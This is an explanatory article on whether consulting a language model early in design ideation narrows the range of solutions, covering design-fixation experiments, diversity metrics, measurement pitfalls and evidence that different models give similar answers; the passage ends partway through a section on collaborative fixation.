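# How early use of language models affects the range of solutions in design work

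## What does it mean to say that a language model narrows a design task?

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes replies to what people type. People now use these models for ideation, the stage of a design task in which they generate possible solutions before choosing one to develop. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) describes firms that generate product concepts at scale this way. Design researchers have long worried that seeing a ready-made solution early limits what a designer thinks of next. Applied to language models, the worry is that people who use one consider fewer kinds of solution than they otherwise would, or that different people end up with similar solutions.

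### One brief, two ways to start

Take a small brief: design a device that helps someone on the third floor of a building without a lift to carry shopping upstairs. Suppose that two designers, Ana and Ben, have forty minutes each. (Both are fictional, and so is everything they draw.)

Ana types the brief into a language model before she sketches anything. The reply lists five ideas: a trolley with clusters of small wheels that roll over the edge of each step, a motorised version of it, a folding cart, a backpack frame, and a padded shoulder bar with hooks for bags. She likes the first trolley and spends the rest of her time working on its wheels, handle and brake.

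Ben draws alone for twenty minutes before using the model. He also starts with a trolley, the obvious idea. Then he tries a rope and pulley in the stairwell, a basket that slides up the handrail, and a fold-down shelf on each landing so that nobody has to carry everything in one go. The model then gives him much the same list as it gave Ana, and he adds the backpack frame to his page.

Ana worked model-first and Ben person-first. Each person's option space is the set of distinct solutions they considered. This definition depends heavily on what counts as distinct, because three trolleys with different wheels could be three solutions or one. Researchers have to distinguish solutions somehow, either by sorting ideas into categories or by computing similarity scores.

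The story doesn't show that Ana did worse. Her trolley may well be the better product, and cutting down the options is part of a designer's job. Psychologists call producing many varied answers divergent thinking, and comparing, choosing and refining them convergent thinking. *Generative AI as a cognitive support tool in early-stage design ideation* points out that early design work needs both. The worry is that options disappear without anybody weighing them. If Ben drops the pulley because a rope in a shared stairwell is dangerous, that is ordinary convergent thinking, but Ana never had the idea of a pulley, so she couldn't evaluate it.

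### One person's range and everybody's range

Individual diversity is how much one person's solutions differ from each other, and collective diversity is how much the solutions of many people differ from each other. The two need not rise and fall together.

If thirty designers working on the shopping brief each draw a trolley, a pulley and a backpack, each designer covers three kinds of solution, and so does the whole group. If each designer instead draws three versions of one idea, and the group has ten different ideas in total, each designer covers one kind and the group covers ten. A tool that led everyone to the same three ideas could therefore make each designer's work more varied while making the thirty designers' work more alike. An increase in similarity between solutions, compared with solutions made without the tool, is called homogenisation.

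The measure that matters depends on who is asking. Ana, working alone, cares about the range of her own ideas. A company that gives the brief to thirty people is paying for thirty different attempts. De Freitas and colleagues describe ideation as a search for outliers, in which one exceptional idea is worth more than dozens of average ones. On that view, the company gains little from thirty competent trolleys if none is exceptional.

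### Three claims that need three comparisons

People who say that language models narrow design work may mean any of these:

- Using a model narrows the range of solutions.
- Using it early narrows the range more than using it late.
- The narrowing outlasts the use.

To test whether using a language model narrows the range of solutions, an experimenter needs a comparison group of designers who work on the same brief, for the same time, without a model. The choice of comparison matters a good deal. These designers might have only pencil and paper, or they might have web search, which offers ready-made solutions of its own.

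Testing the claim about order requires comparing Ana with Ben, since both use the model and have forty minutes, and they differ only in when they use it. Comparing Ana with someone who never used a model cannot test the claim, because late use might narrow the range of solutions just as much. A difference between Ana and Ben also does not show that the model narrowed the range for either of them. Both might have considered more kinds of solution than they would have without it, with Ben considering more than Ana.

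Design researchers made this comparison well before language models. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, report an earlier experiment in which half the participants saw various example solutions before they began and the other half saw them twenty minutes in. Those who saw the examples beforehand covered significantly fewer categories of idea. But Perttula and Liikkanen point out that examples tend to include common ideas that people would have had anyway, so whoever sees them first loses the chance to come up with them. Ben gets credit for his trolley because he drew it before the model listed it, while Ana can't get credit for a trolley because she saw the list first. An experimenter therefore has to decide whether to count only the ideas that a person adds or everything that the person had available, and this choice can change the conclusion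 drawn from the same forty-minute session.

To test the claim about lasting effects, we would take the model away, give Ana a fresh brief (drying laundry in a small flat, say), and compare her work with that of someone who has never used a model for such work. A difference that remains would be a carry-over effect, a change in unassisted work that persists after use of the model has ended. If Ana went back to the shopping problem instead, she might draw trolleys only because she remembered the list, which would tell us little about whether her way of working had changed. A test ten minutes after she stopped using the model would also measure something rather different from a test two months later.

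None of the claims entails the others. A model might narrow solutions a lot whenever people use it, regardless of order, and have no effect afterwards. The practical advice depends on which claims are true. If order matters, Ana should sketch for twenty minutes before she types anything, but otherwise that habit won't help her. If the effect carries over, a designer who sketches first today may still be drawing on habits formed with the model last month.

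### The experiments behind the worry

The worry goes back to Jansson and Smith's 1991 paper "Design Fixation", which reported four experiments. Some participants received only a written brief, while the others received the same brief with a picture of an existing solution. One brief asked for a bicycle rack for a car. According to the entry *Car-Mounted Bicycle Rack* in an online collection of design problems, both the rack and the bicycle had to be easy to mount, and the rack had to fit all bikes and cars without damaging either. Other briefs asked for a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that would not spill.

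*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two groups produced similar numbers of designs, but the designs of people who had seen the picture looked more like it. Good designers borrow, but this result was striking because Jansson and Smith had put faults into the pictures on purpose. Some of the features contradicted the brief, and participants copied them anyway, even after instructions to avoid particular features, according to *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017).

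Smith's later account of the study, in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993), adds that the effect appeared in professional designers as well as engineering students, and that people also copied omissions. The example measuring cup for blind people lacked an important feature, an overflow device, and designers who had seen the example tended to leave the device out too. Deliberate borrowing is a less plausible explanation for this than it would be for a copied handle.

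The participants may have thought they were supposed to imitate the picture. Smith and colleagues tested this with a more open-ended task, in which psychology students invented toys and creatures for an Earth-like planet. In the first experiment, half of the 94 students spent about ninety seconds looking at three examples before each task. All the example creatures had four legs, antennae and a tail. On average, 37% of the creatures drawn by each student who had seen the examples had tails, compared with 15% for students who had not. Students in both groups drew about three creatures each, so the examples affected the creatures' features but not how many the students drew. In a later experiment, the researchers told one group that such examples restrict creativity and asked for creatures as different from them as possible. On average, 53% of that group's creatures had tails, compared with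 16% among students who saw no examples. If the students had only been trying to please the experimenter, that instruction should have stopped them from copying the examples.

Later studies had mixed results. In *Fixation Effects*, Purcell, Williams and colleagues (1993) noted that attempts to replicate Jansson and Smith's 1991 result had largely failed. Their own experiment found a clear effect when designers from the original discipline saw one of the original pictures. They found no effect with designers from other disciplines, or with any designers when they used a different picture. They suspected that an example has to match what a designer already knows to cause fixation. In *The Use of Pictorial Examples in Problem Solving*, Chrysikou and Weisberg (2003) gave the bicycle rack and coffee cup problems to 89 undergraduates who were not design specialists, and did find fixation. But an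 instruction to avoid the example's faults eliminated the effect, which contradicts Jansson and Smith. More than a decade after the original paper, it was still unclear whether a warning is enough to prevent fixation.

Expertise doesn't seem to reliably protect designers from fixation. In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues asked academics at a 2008 workshop, most of whom taught or researched engineering design, to design a device for shelling peanuts without electricity. Those who saw an example solution showed significant fixation and were only partly aware of it. Studies that rely on asking designers whether a tool influenced them may therefore miss some of its influence.

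The broadest check on the basic finding is *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced fewer categories of idea and more ideas related to the example, which supports the finding despite the uneven replications. However, their ideas were also more novel, so people can explore a narrower range without producing worse ideas.

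### Fixation is not quite the same as anchoring

Jansson and Smith defined design fixation as "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits the output of conceptual design. A fixated designer sticks to features of an example or a first idea in a way that limits later ideas. *How Visualization Designers Perceive and Use Inspiration* (2025) quotes a second version from the same paper, in which the adherence is only "sometimes counterproductive". That qualification is sensible because, as Crilly and Cardoso point out, a new design in aerospace or healthcare can mean expensive testing and certification, so repeating an old solution may be the right choice even when the designer does it unknowingly. They prefer to define fixation neutrally, as "a restricted exploration of the design space due to an unconscious bias".

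De Freitas and colleagues call fixation in an individual "cognitive fixation" and keep "design fixation" for creators who converge on the same examples. In most of the older literature, however, "design fixation" refers to fixation in an individual designer, which can reduce collective diversity if many designers see the same example.

Anchoring, the wider term, is the influence of early information on later judgements or ideas. Its best-known form is numerical, and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made it famous in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), a paper on the rules of thumb people use to make estimates. In one demonstration, described in Read the Sequences' *Anchoring and Adjustment*, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 45% among those who saw the wheel stop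 at 65, and 25% among those who saw it stop at 10.

In the anchoring experiment, the number on the wheel had nothing to do with the question about Africa. It pulled a single estimate up or down a scale, and the error could be measured against a correct answer. In design fixation, the example is a relevant solution to the problem, and it changes which kinds of solution people come up with. There is no such scale and usually no correct answer, so an average would not reveal that a kind of solution is missing. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues illustrate this with a team discussing green transport for a city. Someone suggests electric buses, and the team spends an hour on variations with electric motors, until an intern who arrived late asks about bicycles.

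### How a language model comes by its answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given Ana's brief, it computes the probability of each possible next token, selects one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probabilities come from patterns in the training text. Developers then have people judge sample answers, and train the model further to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. De Freitas and colleagues argue that if the judges favour familiar, conventional responses, this further training pushes the model towards typical ones.

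Each token depends on everything before it, so a list that opens with a trolley is more likely to continue with similar designs. Ana, Ben and anyone else who types the same brief into the same model also get answers drawn from the same probabilities, so those answers may differ in wording but not much in substance. A popular model's idea of a shopping trolley can therefore reach everybody who asks, whereas the pictures in Jansson and Smith's experiments reached only the participants. This makes fixation a concern for designers as a group, which it mostly wasn't in 1991.

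Still, the comparison with those pictures is loose. The participants who saw them got an example they had not requested and could not question. Ana has five ideas, and she can ask for fifty more, or for strange ones. If some of these are ideas she would never have reached alone, the model has widened her option space. Perttula and Liikkanen suggest that if an example has its effect by locking a designer into one view of the problem, two or more sufficiently different examples should prevent that effect.

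A set of solutions can be varied and still be narrow if they all share a feature or an assumption. Smith and colleagues showed their students three creatures, and the students still copied what the three had in common. Every item on Ana's list depends on her walking up the stairs with all of her shopping at once, even though the list includes wheels, a motor, straps and hooks.

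## How do researchers measure the range of solutions?

Ana's list could count as five solutions, or as one, since every device on it carries all the shopping in one trip. Researchers have several ways of deciding, which don't always give the same result.

### Counting categories

The most direct method is to have people sort the ideas into categories and count the categories. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, collected 1,271 ideas in response to prompts such as how to make a stuffed toy animal more fun to play with. They identified 181 categories by reading the ideas. The people sorting the ideas didn't know which ones participants had produced with ChatGPT, so they couldn't treat those differently. Each participant's score was the number of categories their ideas fell into.

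The number of different solutions counted depends on how fine the categories are. *Assessing the Variety of a Concept Space* (Majumder, Pal and Chakrabarti, 2024) gives the example of five concepts for pumping water. The five use only two physical principles, centrifugal force and positive displacement, but each has its own working principle. Someone sorting them could reasonably count two kinds of pump or five.

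A plain count also ignores how evenly the ideas are spread. Suppose one designer lists eight trolleys, a pulley and a backpack, while another lists four trolleys, three pulleys and three backpacks. Both cover three categories. The Gini–Simpson index, which ecologists use for species, tells them apart. It is the probability that two ideas picked at random from a list belong to different categories:

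$$V = 1 - \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of ideas and $n_i$ is the number in category $i$. The designer with eight trolleys scores 0.38, and the other scores 0.73.

Longer lists tend to contain more categories, so if a model helps people write more ideas, the number of categories can rise even if the ideas are no more varied. Anderson and colleagues' participants produced about 15% more ideas with ChatGPT than with a deck of cryptic creative prompts, and their ideas covered about 27% more categories. List length probably doesn't explain all of that increase. But the ideas written with ChatGPT were also more detailed, and the coders tagged each idea with every category that applied, so one wordy idea could count toward several categories.

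Dividing the number of categories by the number of ideas can produce a score that falls when a designer explores more, as Majumder and colleagues explain. A 2003 scheme by Shah and colleagues for scoring engineering concepts uses a similar calculation. Suppose Ben has four ideas in four categories, or one category per idea. If he adds a backpack frame and a second trolley, he covers five categories with six ideas, and his score drops to 0.83. It is safer to draw the same number of ideas at random from each list and count the categories they cover.

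### Comparing ideas with embeddings

Sorting a thousand ideas by hand is slow, so many researchers use a program to compare the texts. The program turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* with three product ideas for students. An adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop riser have similar embeddings, while the embedding of a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack is very different from both.

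We can treat each embedding as an arrow and ask how closely two arrows point in the same direction. The usual score is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The formula multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists, adds the results, and divides the sum by the product of the two arrows' lengths. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

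To score a whole set of $n$ ideas, researchers average the similarity over every pair. They often define diversity as one minus that average:

$$\bar{S} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(x_i,x_j), \qquad D = 1-\bar{S}$$

As an example, three ideas could have the embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. All three vectors have length 1, so we can ignore the bottom of the fraction.

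- A and B: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8
- A and C: 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0
- B and C: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

The mean is 1.4 / 3 = 0.467, so diversity is 0.533.

With thousands of texts there are millions of pairs, and Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, use a shortcut. If every arrow has length 1 and $s$ is the sum of all the arrows, then

$$\bar{S} = \frac{s\cdot s - n}{n(n-1)}$$

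In the example, $s$ is (1.8, 1.6), so $s \cdot s$ is 5.8 and the score is again (5.8 − 3) / 6, or 0.467. The score is higher when the arrows point in similar directions, because arrows that point in different directions partly cancel and make the sum shorter.

A related measure uses the average embedding of the group and asks how far each idea lies from it:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[1-\cos(x_i,\bar{x})\right]$$

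Anderson and colleagues compare ideas with a group average. Terwiesch and colleagues leave each idea out of the average it is compared with, so that it isn't partly compared with itself. They also use a minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the ideas, and average the lengths of those links.

These measures give quite different numbers for the same three ideas:

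| Measure | Result for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| One minus mean pairwise similarity | 0.533 |
| Mean distance from the average of all three | 0.197 |
| Mean distance from the average of the other two | 0.416 |
| Mean distance to the nearest other idea | 0.267 |
| Mean link in the minimum spanning tree | 0.300 |

None of these measures is wrong, but a reader has to check which one a paper used, because "diversity" can refer to any of them. In Carichon, Sharma and colleagues' *IDEAFix* (2026), a test of idea generation by language models, the main text describes diversity as the average distance between all pairs of ideas. The formula in the appendix instead averages each idea's distance to its nearest neighbour, which would halve the score here. This second measure also tends to make longer lists look less diverse, because adding an idea can reduce an existing idea's distance to its nearest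 neighbour but can never increase it. The average over all pairs has no such built-in tendency.

### Overlap with the model's suggestions

Researchers may also want to know how close people's ideas are to what the model suggested. One simple version takes each of the person's ideas $p_i$, finds the most similar suggestion $m_k$, and averages the results:

$$O = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_k \cos(p_i,m_k)$$

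Other versions exist. The one in *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the similarities to all the suggestions into a single length, so it can exceed 1. Under either formula, people who ask the model for more suggestions tend to score higher because there are more suggestions to resemble.

Some overlap would occur without any influence, since most people given the shopping brief would think of a trolley. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) therefore also measures how closely people without AI assistance matched the same suggestion. It scores wording and meaning separately, using the Jaccard index for wording. This is the number of different words that two texts share, divided by the number of different words in the two combined. "Folding cart with wheels" and "cart with folding wheels" score 1, although they describe different carts, while "rope and pulley" and "hoist"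 score 0 despite their similar meaning.

High overlap does not necessarily mean low diversity. Overlap is evidence of where ideas came from, or at least of what they resemble. Suppose the model suggests A, B and C, and Ana copies all three. Her overlap is 1, the maximum, but her diversity is still 0.533. If another designer ignores the model and draws three nearly identical pulleys, his diversity is low, and his overlap may be low too.

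### One person's ideas or everybody's

Suppose four people each list the same three concepts, like the thirty designers who all drew a trolley, a pulley and a backpack. The group then has three distinct concepts, when it could have had twelve.

With A, B and C as the shared concepts, each person's diversity is 0.533. If we pool the twelve ideas and average over all 66 pairs, diversity falls to 0.388, because 18 of those pairs match exactly. An experimenter who calculated only the individual scores would see no loss. The pooled score reflects the repetition but doesn't show that the group had three concepts, so it is useful to report the number of distinct concepts too.

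Anderson and colleagues found different results for the group and for individuals. Their participants used 2023 versions of ChatGPT 3.5 for some prompts and a card deck for others. With ChatGPT, people's ideas were closer to the average of everybody's ideas, but the researchers detected no change in how far each person's ideas were from that person's own average. Individuals also scored higher on the category count when they used ChatGPT.

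*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) measures the range of ideas separately for individuals and groups, and simulates groups by sampling ideas at random from different participants. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) mixes the two levels. It compares a pool of ideas from many different students with GPT-4 pools that are mostly lists of 100 ideas from a single session, which seems unfair to the model.

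The bias may be in the opposite direction. Diversity dropped sharply when Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produce each idea in a fresh session. A plausible reason is that a model writing a long list can avoid the ideas it has already listed, whereas a fresh session starts again from the most likely answer. Separate sessions also more closely resemble a hundred designers each using their own chat.

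### Wording and length can distort the scores

An embedding reflects a whole text, including its style and vocabulary, so people who borrow a model's phrasing could look as if they had borrowed its ideas. Anderson and colleagues warn that shared nouns may have an especially strong effect on the similarity score. For example, a pulley for shopping bags and a trolley for shopping bags are different solutions, but they could score as similar because their descriptions share most of their nouns.

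The researchers tested their embeddings against the human coders by having a program assign each idea to the categories whose average embeddings were most similar to its own. The program agreed with the coders 59% of the time, compared with about 3% for random assignment. That is probably good enough for comparing large groups of ideas, but it is a weak basis for judging whether one designer's two sketches are different.

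Another check is to rewrite all the ideas in the same style and measure again. Terwiesch and colleagues compared product ideas that students wrote in 2021 with ideas from a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Average pairwise similarity was 0.22 among the students' ideas and 0.41 among GPT-4's ideas from the same prompt. After a language model rephrased all the ideas, 80% of the gap remained. For a second set of GPT-4 ideas, generated from a prompt that included examples of good ideas, 90% remained. So wording accounted for some of the difference, but most of it was in the content. This may not hold elsewhere. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that programmers' code had grown more alike in syntax but not in approach.

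Text length can also distort similarity scores. Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10 words, then its first 20, and so on up to 150. The comments and their authors stayed the same, but average similarity rose from 0.904 to 0.968 as the excerpts got longer, as measured with DeBERTa, an encoder (a program that produces embeddings) that was not trained to compare sentences. Similarity also rose substantially with one encoder built to compare sentences, but barely changed with another.

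The encoders also have very different baselines. Random pairs of comments had an average similarity of 0.92 with DeBERTa and 0.11 with the encoder that stayed nearly flat. We can therefore learn almost nothing from a score of 0.9 without knowing how unrelated texts score with the same encoder.

This matters most for studies that follow a website over several years, because the typical length of posts changes. Liu had earlier reported that right-leaning Reddit comments became more alike after late 2022, while left-leaning ones changed much less. When the two researchers replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81% of that difference remained, so length alone could produce most of the finding.

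Randomised experiments are safer, particularly with encoders designed to compare sentences, but random assignment doesn't guarantee equal lengths if the model makes people write more. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, AI-assisted short stories were 10–17% longer than unassisted ones. Liu and Shu reanalysed the stories and still found greater similarity among the assisted ones after controlling for length, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06). They also tried a common correction, which subtracts the average embedding and rescales the remainder, but it reversed the result. Comparing texts of similar length is a safer remedy.

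### 465 pairs are not 465 people

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, compared 31 people who used ChatGPT with 30 who didn't. If each of the 31 ChatGPT users contributes one answer, there are 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs of answers to compare. These pairs still come from only 31 people. Each person appears in 30 of them, so one very odd answer lowers 30 similarity scores at once.

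A standard statistical test that treats the 465 scores as independent will exaggerate how certain the result is. The size of the error depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the scores of two pairs that have a person in common. The true standard error, which is the usual measure of uncertainty in an average, exceeds the naive one by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+2(n-2)\rho}$$

With 31 people and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is about 2.6. A difference that looked three standard errors from zero would then be little more than one standard error from zero, and could easily arise by chance.

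Giving each person a single score, their average similarity to everyone else, only partly solves the problem because the scores are still calculated from the same answers. A permutation test works better. The researcher randomly reassigns people to the two groups thousands of times, recalculates the difference between the groups each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the real difference. If each person wrote several ideas, all of that person's ideas have to stay in the same group.

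## Why might an early answer from a model narrow later ideas?

If thirty designers consult a model before they sketch a trolley, their designs could end up similar for two reasons. The model may have given them all much the same suggestions, which could make their work alike without affecting how anyone thinks. Reading the suggestions may also have changed how each designer searched for ideas afterwards, so that fewer alternatives came to mind. This could happen even to a designer working alone, and both effects can occur in the same session. Giving every designer a different list would deal with the shared suggestions, but each designer might still get stuck on the list they received.

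### Different models give similar answers

Some overlap is to be expected when everyone uses the same model, and the obvious fix would be to use different ones. Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, point out that earlier studies looked at people using a single model, so it was unclear whether the narrowing came from that model or from language models in general. They gave three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. An earlier version of the paper, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), gives the method and figures.

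In the alternative uses task, a standard test, people list unusual uses for everyday objects, in this case a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. In another test, they start from a word such as "snow" and give a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. In the last, they give ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

For the main comparison, Wenger and Kenett used seven models, each from a different company, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. They turned each complete list of answers into one embedding and calculated the distance between two lists as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. A smaller distance means more similar answers.

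| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, slightly ahead on two tests and slightly behind on the chain of words. The similarity shows up only when we compare models with each other. Ana could be happy with her list and have no way of knowing that a designer using a rival product had received much the same one.

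The paper's p-values are extremely small, but the tests treat pairs of lists as independent, and seven models give only 21 pairs for each prompt. The size of the gap is more informative, and it depends partly on format. When Wenger and Kenett kept only the one-word answers to the alternative uses task, the average distance rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which roughly halves the gap. Phrasing may therefore explain a fair part of the original gap, but not all of it. The researchers recruited participants online, and some may have used AI, but that would tend to make people's answers more alike and hide some of the gap.

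Switching to another company's model doesn't seem to help much. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* that models from the same company were even more alike than those from different companies. In the 2025 figures, however, the difference was tiny and not statistically significant. The average distance was 0.441 between five versions of Llama and 0.445 between models from different companies.

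Wenger and Kenett also tried raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. If $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$, a temperature of $T$ changes it to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model opens its answer to the shopping brief with a trolley 50% of the time, a backpack 30% of the time and a pulley 20% of the time. Two fresh sessions would open with the same idea 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). At a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 42%, 32% and 26%, and the chance of a match falls to 35%, close to the minimum of one in three for three ideas.

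The temperature setting applies to every token, not just the word that decides between a trolley and a pulley. Once a model has written "a trolley with rubber", few continuations make sense, and a high temperature also makes the senseless ones more likely. According to Dolan, higher temperatures made the answers more varied, but the models soon produced gibberish that no longer met the task's requirements. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) also found that raising the temperature did not close the gap between GPT-4o and people.

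### Newer models have become more alike

Wenger and Kenett's seven models date from around 2024, and companies have since released several newer generations. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), including Wenger, looked for a trend in 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model did the alternative uses task for ten objects and answered 100 open-ended requests from real conversations. The researchers divided the release dates into nine periods and compared each model only with other companies' models from the same period.

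Newer models are clearly more alike than older ones on the alternative uses task, where the average distance between models fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. They are only slightly more alike on real requests, where the average distance fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Some companies had released many more models than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time picking one model at random from each company in each period, and the distance fell in every run.

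Patel and colleagues leave a check on response length for later work. Liu and Shu found, using Reddit excerpts, that texts can score as more similar just because they are longer. The alternative uses result has the same weakness, because the researchers embedded each list of uses as a single text. Another limitation is that each model answered each prompt only once.

Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern without using embeddings. They asked 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions for ten fitness product ideas each. A language model then gave each idea one category for its field (such as strength or recovery), one for the psychological need it served (such as fun or convenience) and one for its form (such as an app or a wearable device). There were 28 categories altogether. In total, the people's ideas covered 208 different combinations of categories, and GPT-4o's covered 89.

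Deng and colleagues then looked at first ideas alone, since nothing earlier in the session could have influenced them. In groups of ten, people's first ideas covered an average of 14.3 categories, while GPT-4o's covered 8.7 and those of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, covered 4.2. The minimum is three, when all ten ideas share the same field, need and form. So ten people who each opened a fresh session with the newer model would start from almost the same kind of product.

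The similarity extends beyond creativity tests and fitness gadgets. Carichon and colleagues gave five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, a set of 81 briefs for products, services, strategies and procedures, and found persistent similarity between the models' solutions.

### Where typical answers come from

In Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*, Wenger explains that she expected this similarity because companies train their models for the same goal and on much the same data, essentially the whole internet. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) adds that many models probably draw on the same large collections of web pages, such as Common Crawl. The models also have similar internal designs, and companies use overlapping methods to refine them after the initial training. Some developers also train one model on the output of another, which would make the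 two more alike.

These are good reasons for two companies' models to resemble each other, but they don't explain why models vary less than people do, since a large collection of web pages contains writing by a huge variety of people.

Deng and colleagues suggest that a group of people starts with many different ideas because each person knows only a small and idiosyncratic part of what there is to know. A birdwatcher asked for a fitness product, for example, might propose a hiking app that follows migration routes. In the researchers' account, training a model to predict text combines patterns from the writing of birdwatchers and millions of other people into one set of probabilities, and every session draws on that same set.

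However, merging can't fully explain the gap that Deng and colleagues found. Imagine that a model reproduced exactly how often people open with each idea. If 50% of people think of a trolley first, 30% of a backpack and 20% of a pulley, then two people picked at random will match 38% of the time, and so will two sessions of the model. The first ideas from a hundred sessions would be about as varied as those from a hundred people. To produce the gap, something must make the common ideas more common in the model's answers than they are among people.

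The training text might favour ordinary solutions, if people write about them more often than they think of them. The later stage of training on human judgements might also do this, if the judges prefer familiar answers, which researchers call typicality bias. If this bias had the same effect on the shopping brief as lowering the temperature to 0.5, the trolley's share would rise from 50% to 66%, the pulley's would fall from 20% to 11%, and two sessions would give the same solution 50% of the time.

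Deng and colleagues' account is plausible, but they argue for it rather than test it. A direct test would compare the same model before and after preference training, with everything else held constant. Wenger and Kenett used only commercial models that had already been through safety and conversational training, and Dolan notes that models without that training might behave differently. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, also mention evidence that people don't always prefer the familiar and sometimes favor unusual, improbable alternatives that language models avoid.

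### Early ideas steer later ones within a reply

Deng and colleagues give an example of how an early idea in a list could influence the later ones. If a smart device that tracks progress appears near the top of a list of fitness products, many later ideas may also combine sensors with some form of feedback.

To measure this, they counted how many different categories each person or GPT-4o session had covered after each of ten ideas. Both people and GPT-4o added about 1.02 new categories per idea, out of a possible three, so the model's range grew within a session at about the same rate as a person's. GPT-4o differed in that its separate sessions began with more similar ideas than different people did.

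Deng and colleagues interpret the slow growth in the number of categories as fixation, but their count can't establish that early ideas caused it. Anyone drawing ten ideas from a limited stock will find fewer new categories as they go on, even if no idea influences the next. A stronger test would be to make the model start with a pulley in half of the sessions and a trolley in the other half, then measure how closely the remaining nine ideas resemble the first.

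Ana's list probably starts with ideas similar to other people's. If early ideas do steer later ones, the rest of her list will probably resemble theirs too.

### How reading an idea might change the search for others

So far this concerns only the text on Ana's screen. A narrowed search would take place in her memory.

Psychologists often picture memory as a network that links related concepts. *From semantic memory to collective creativity* (2026) describes a common family of models in which people think of ideas by searching such a network in a partly random way. One influential version is search for ideas in associative memory, from *How the group affects the mind* (Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006). In this model, a person activates some relevant knowledge, perhaps about things that roll, and then uses it to produce ideas. They repeat the process, and repeated failures to find anything new affect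 how long they persist.

Reading "trolley" activates wheels, handles and brakes, so these come to mind more easily in the next search. Other ideas then face more competition. As a simple illustration, suppose each idea has a strength in Ana's memory, and the chance that a search finds it is its share of the total:

$$P(i) = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

If the trolley has a strength of 4, the backpack 3 and the pulley 1, each search has a one in eight chance of finding the pulley, and Ana has a 74% chance of finding it at least once in ten searches. If she then reads a list that includes a trolley and a backpack, and their strengths double to 8 and 6, her searches will tend to find those two more often. The pulley's strength is still 1, but the chance of finding it falls to one in fifteen per search and 50% over ten searches.

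Deng and colleagues describe two other memory effects that could contribute. In part-list cueing, reminding people of some items on a list makes the remaining items harder to recall. In unconscious plagiarism, people reproduce something they have seen while believing they thought of it themselves. The second effect would help explain why designers often misjudge how much an example has influenced them.

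A suggestion could also interrupt a train of thought. If Ben is working through ways to use the handrail and a list of backpacks appears, he may switch to straps and never return to the handrail. Nijstad and Stroebe describe interference with both stages of the search, but they attribute it to group members having to wait for each other to finish speaking. Ben can read the model's list whenever he likes, so their finding is only weak evidence about his case.

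### What happened when people saw each other's ideas

Kohn and Smith (2010), in *Collaborative fixation*, tested the effect of seeing other people's ideas in three experiments, which Fradera (2011) describes in *Stuck on your ideas*. Undergraduates spent twenty minutes at a computer listing ways to improve Texas A&M University. Half worked in groups of four and could see the other members' ideas in a chat window. The others worked alone, and the researchers later combined their lists in sets of four. The combined lists contained more ideas and covered more categories than those of the groups.

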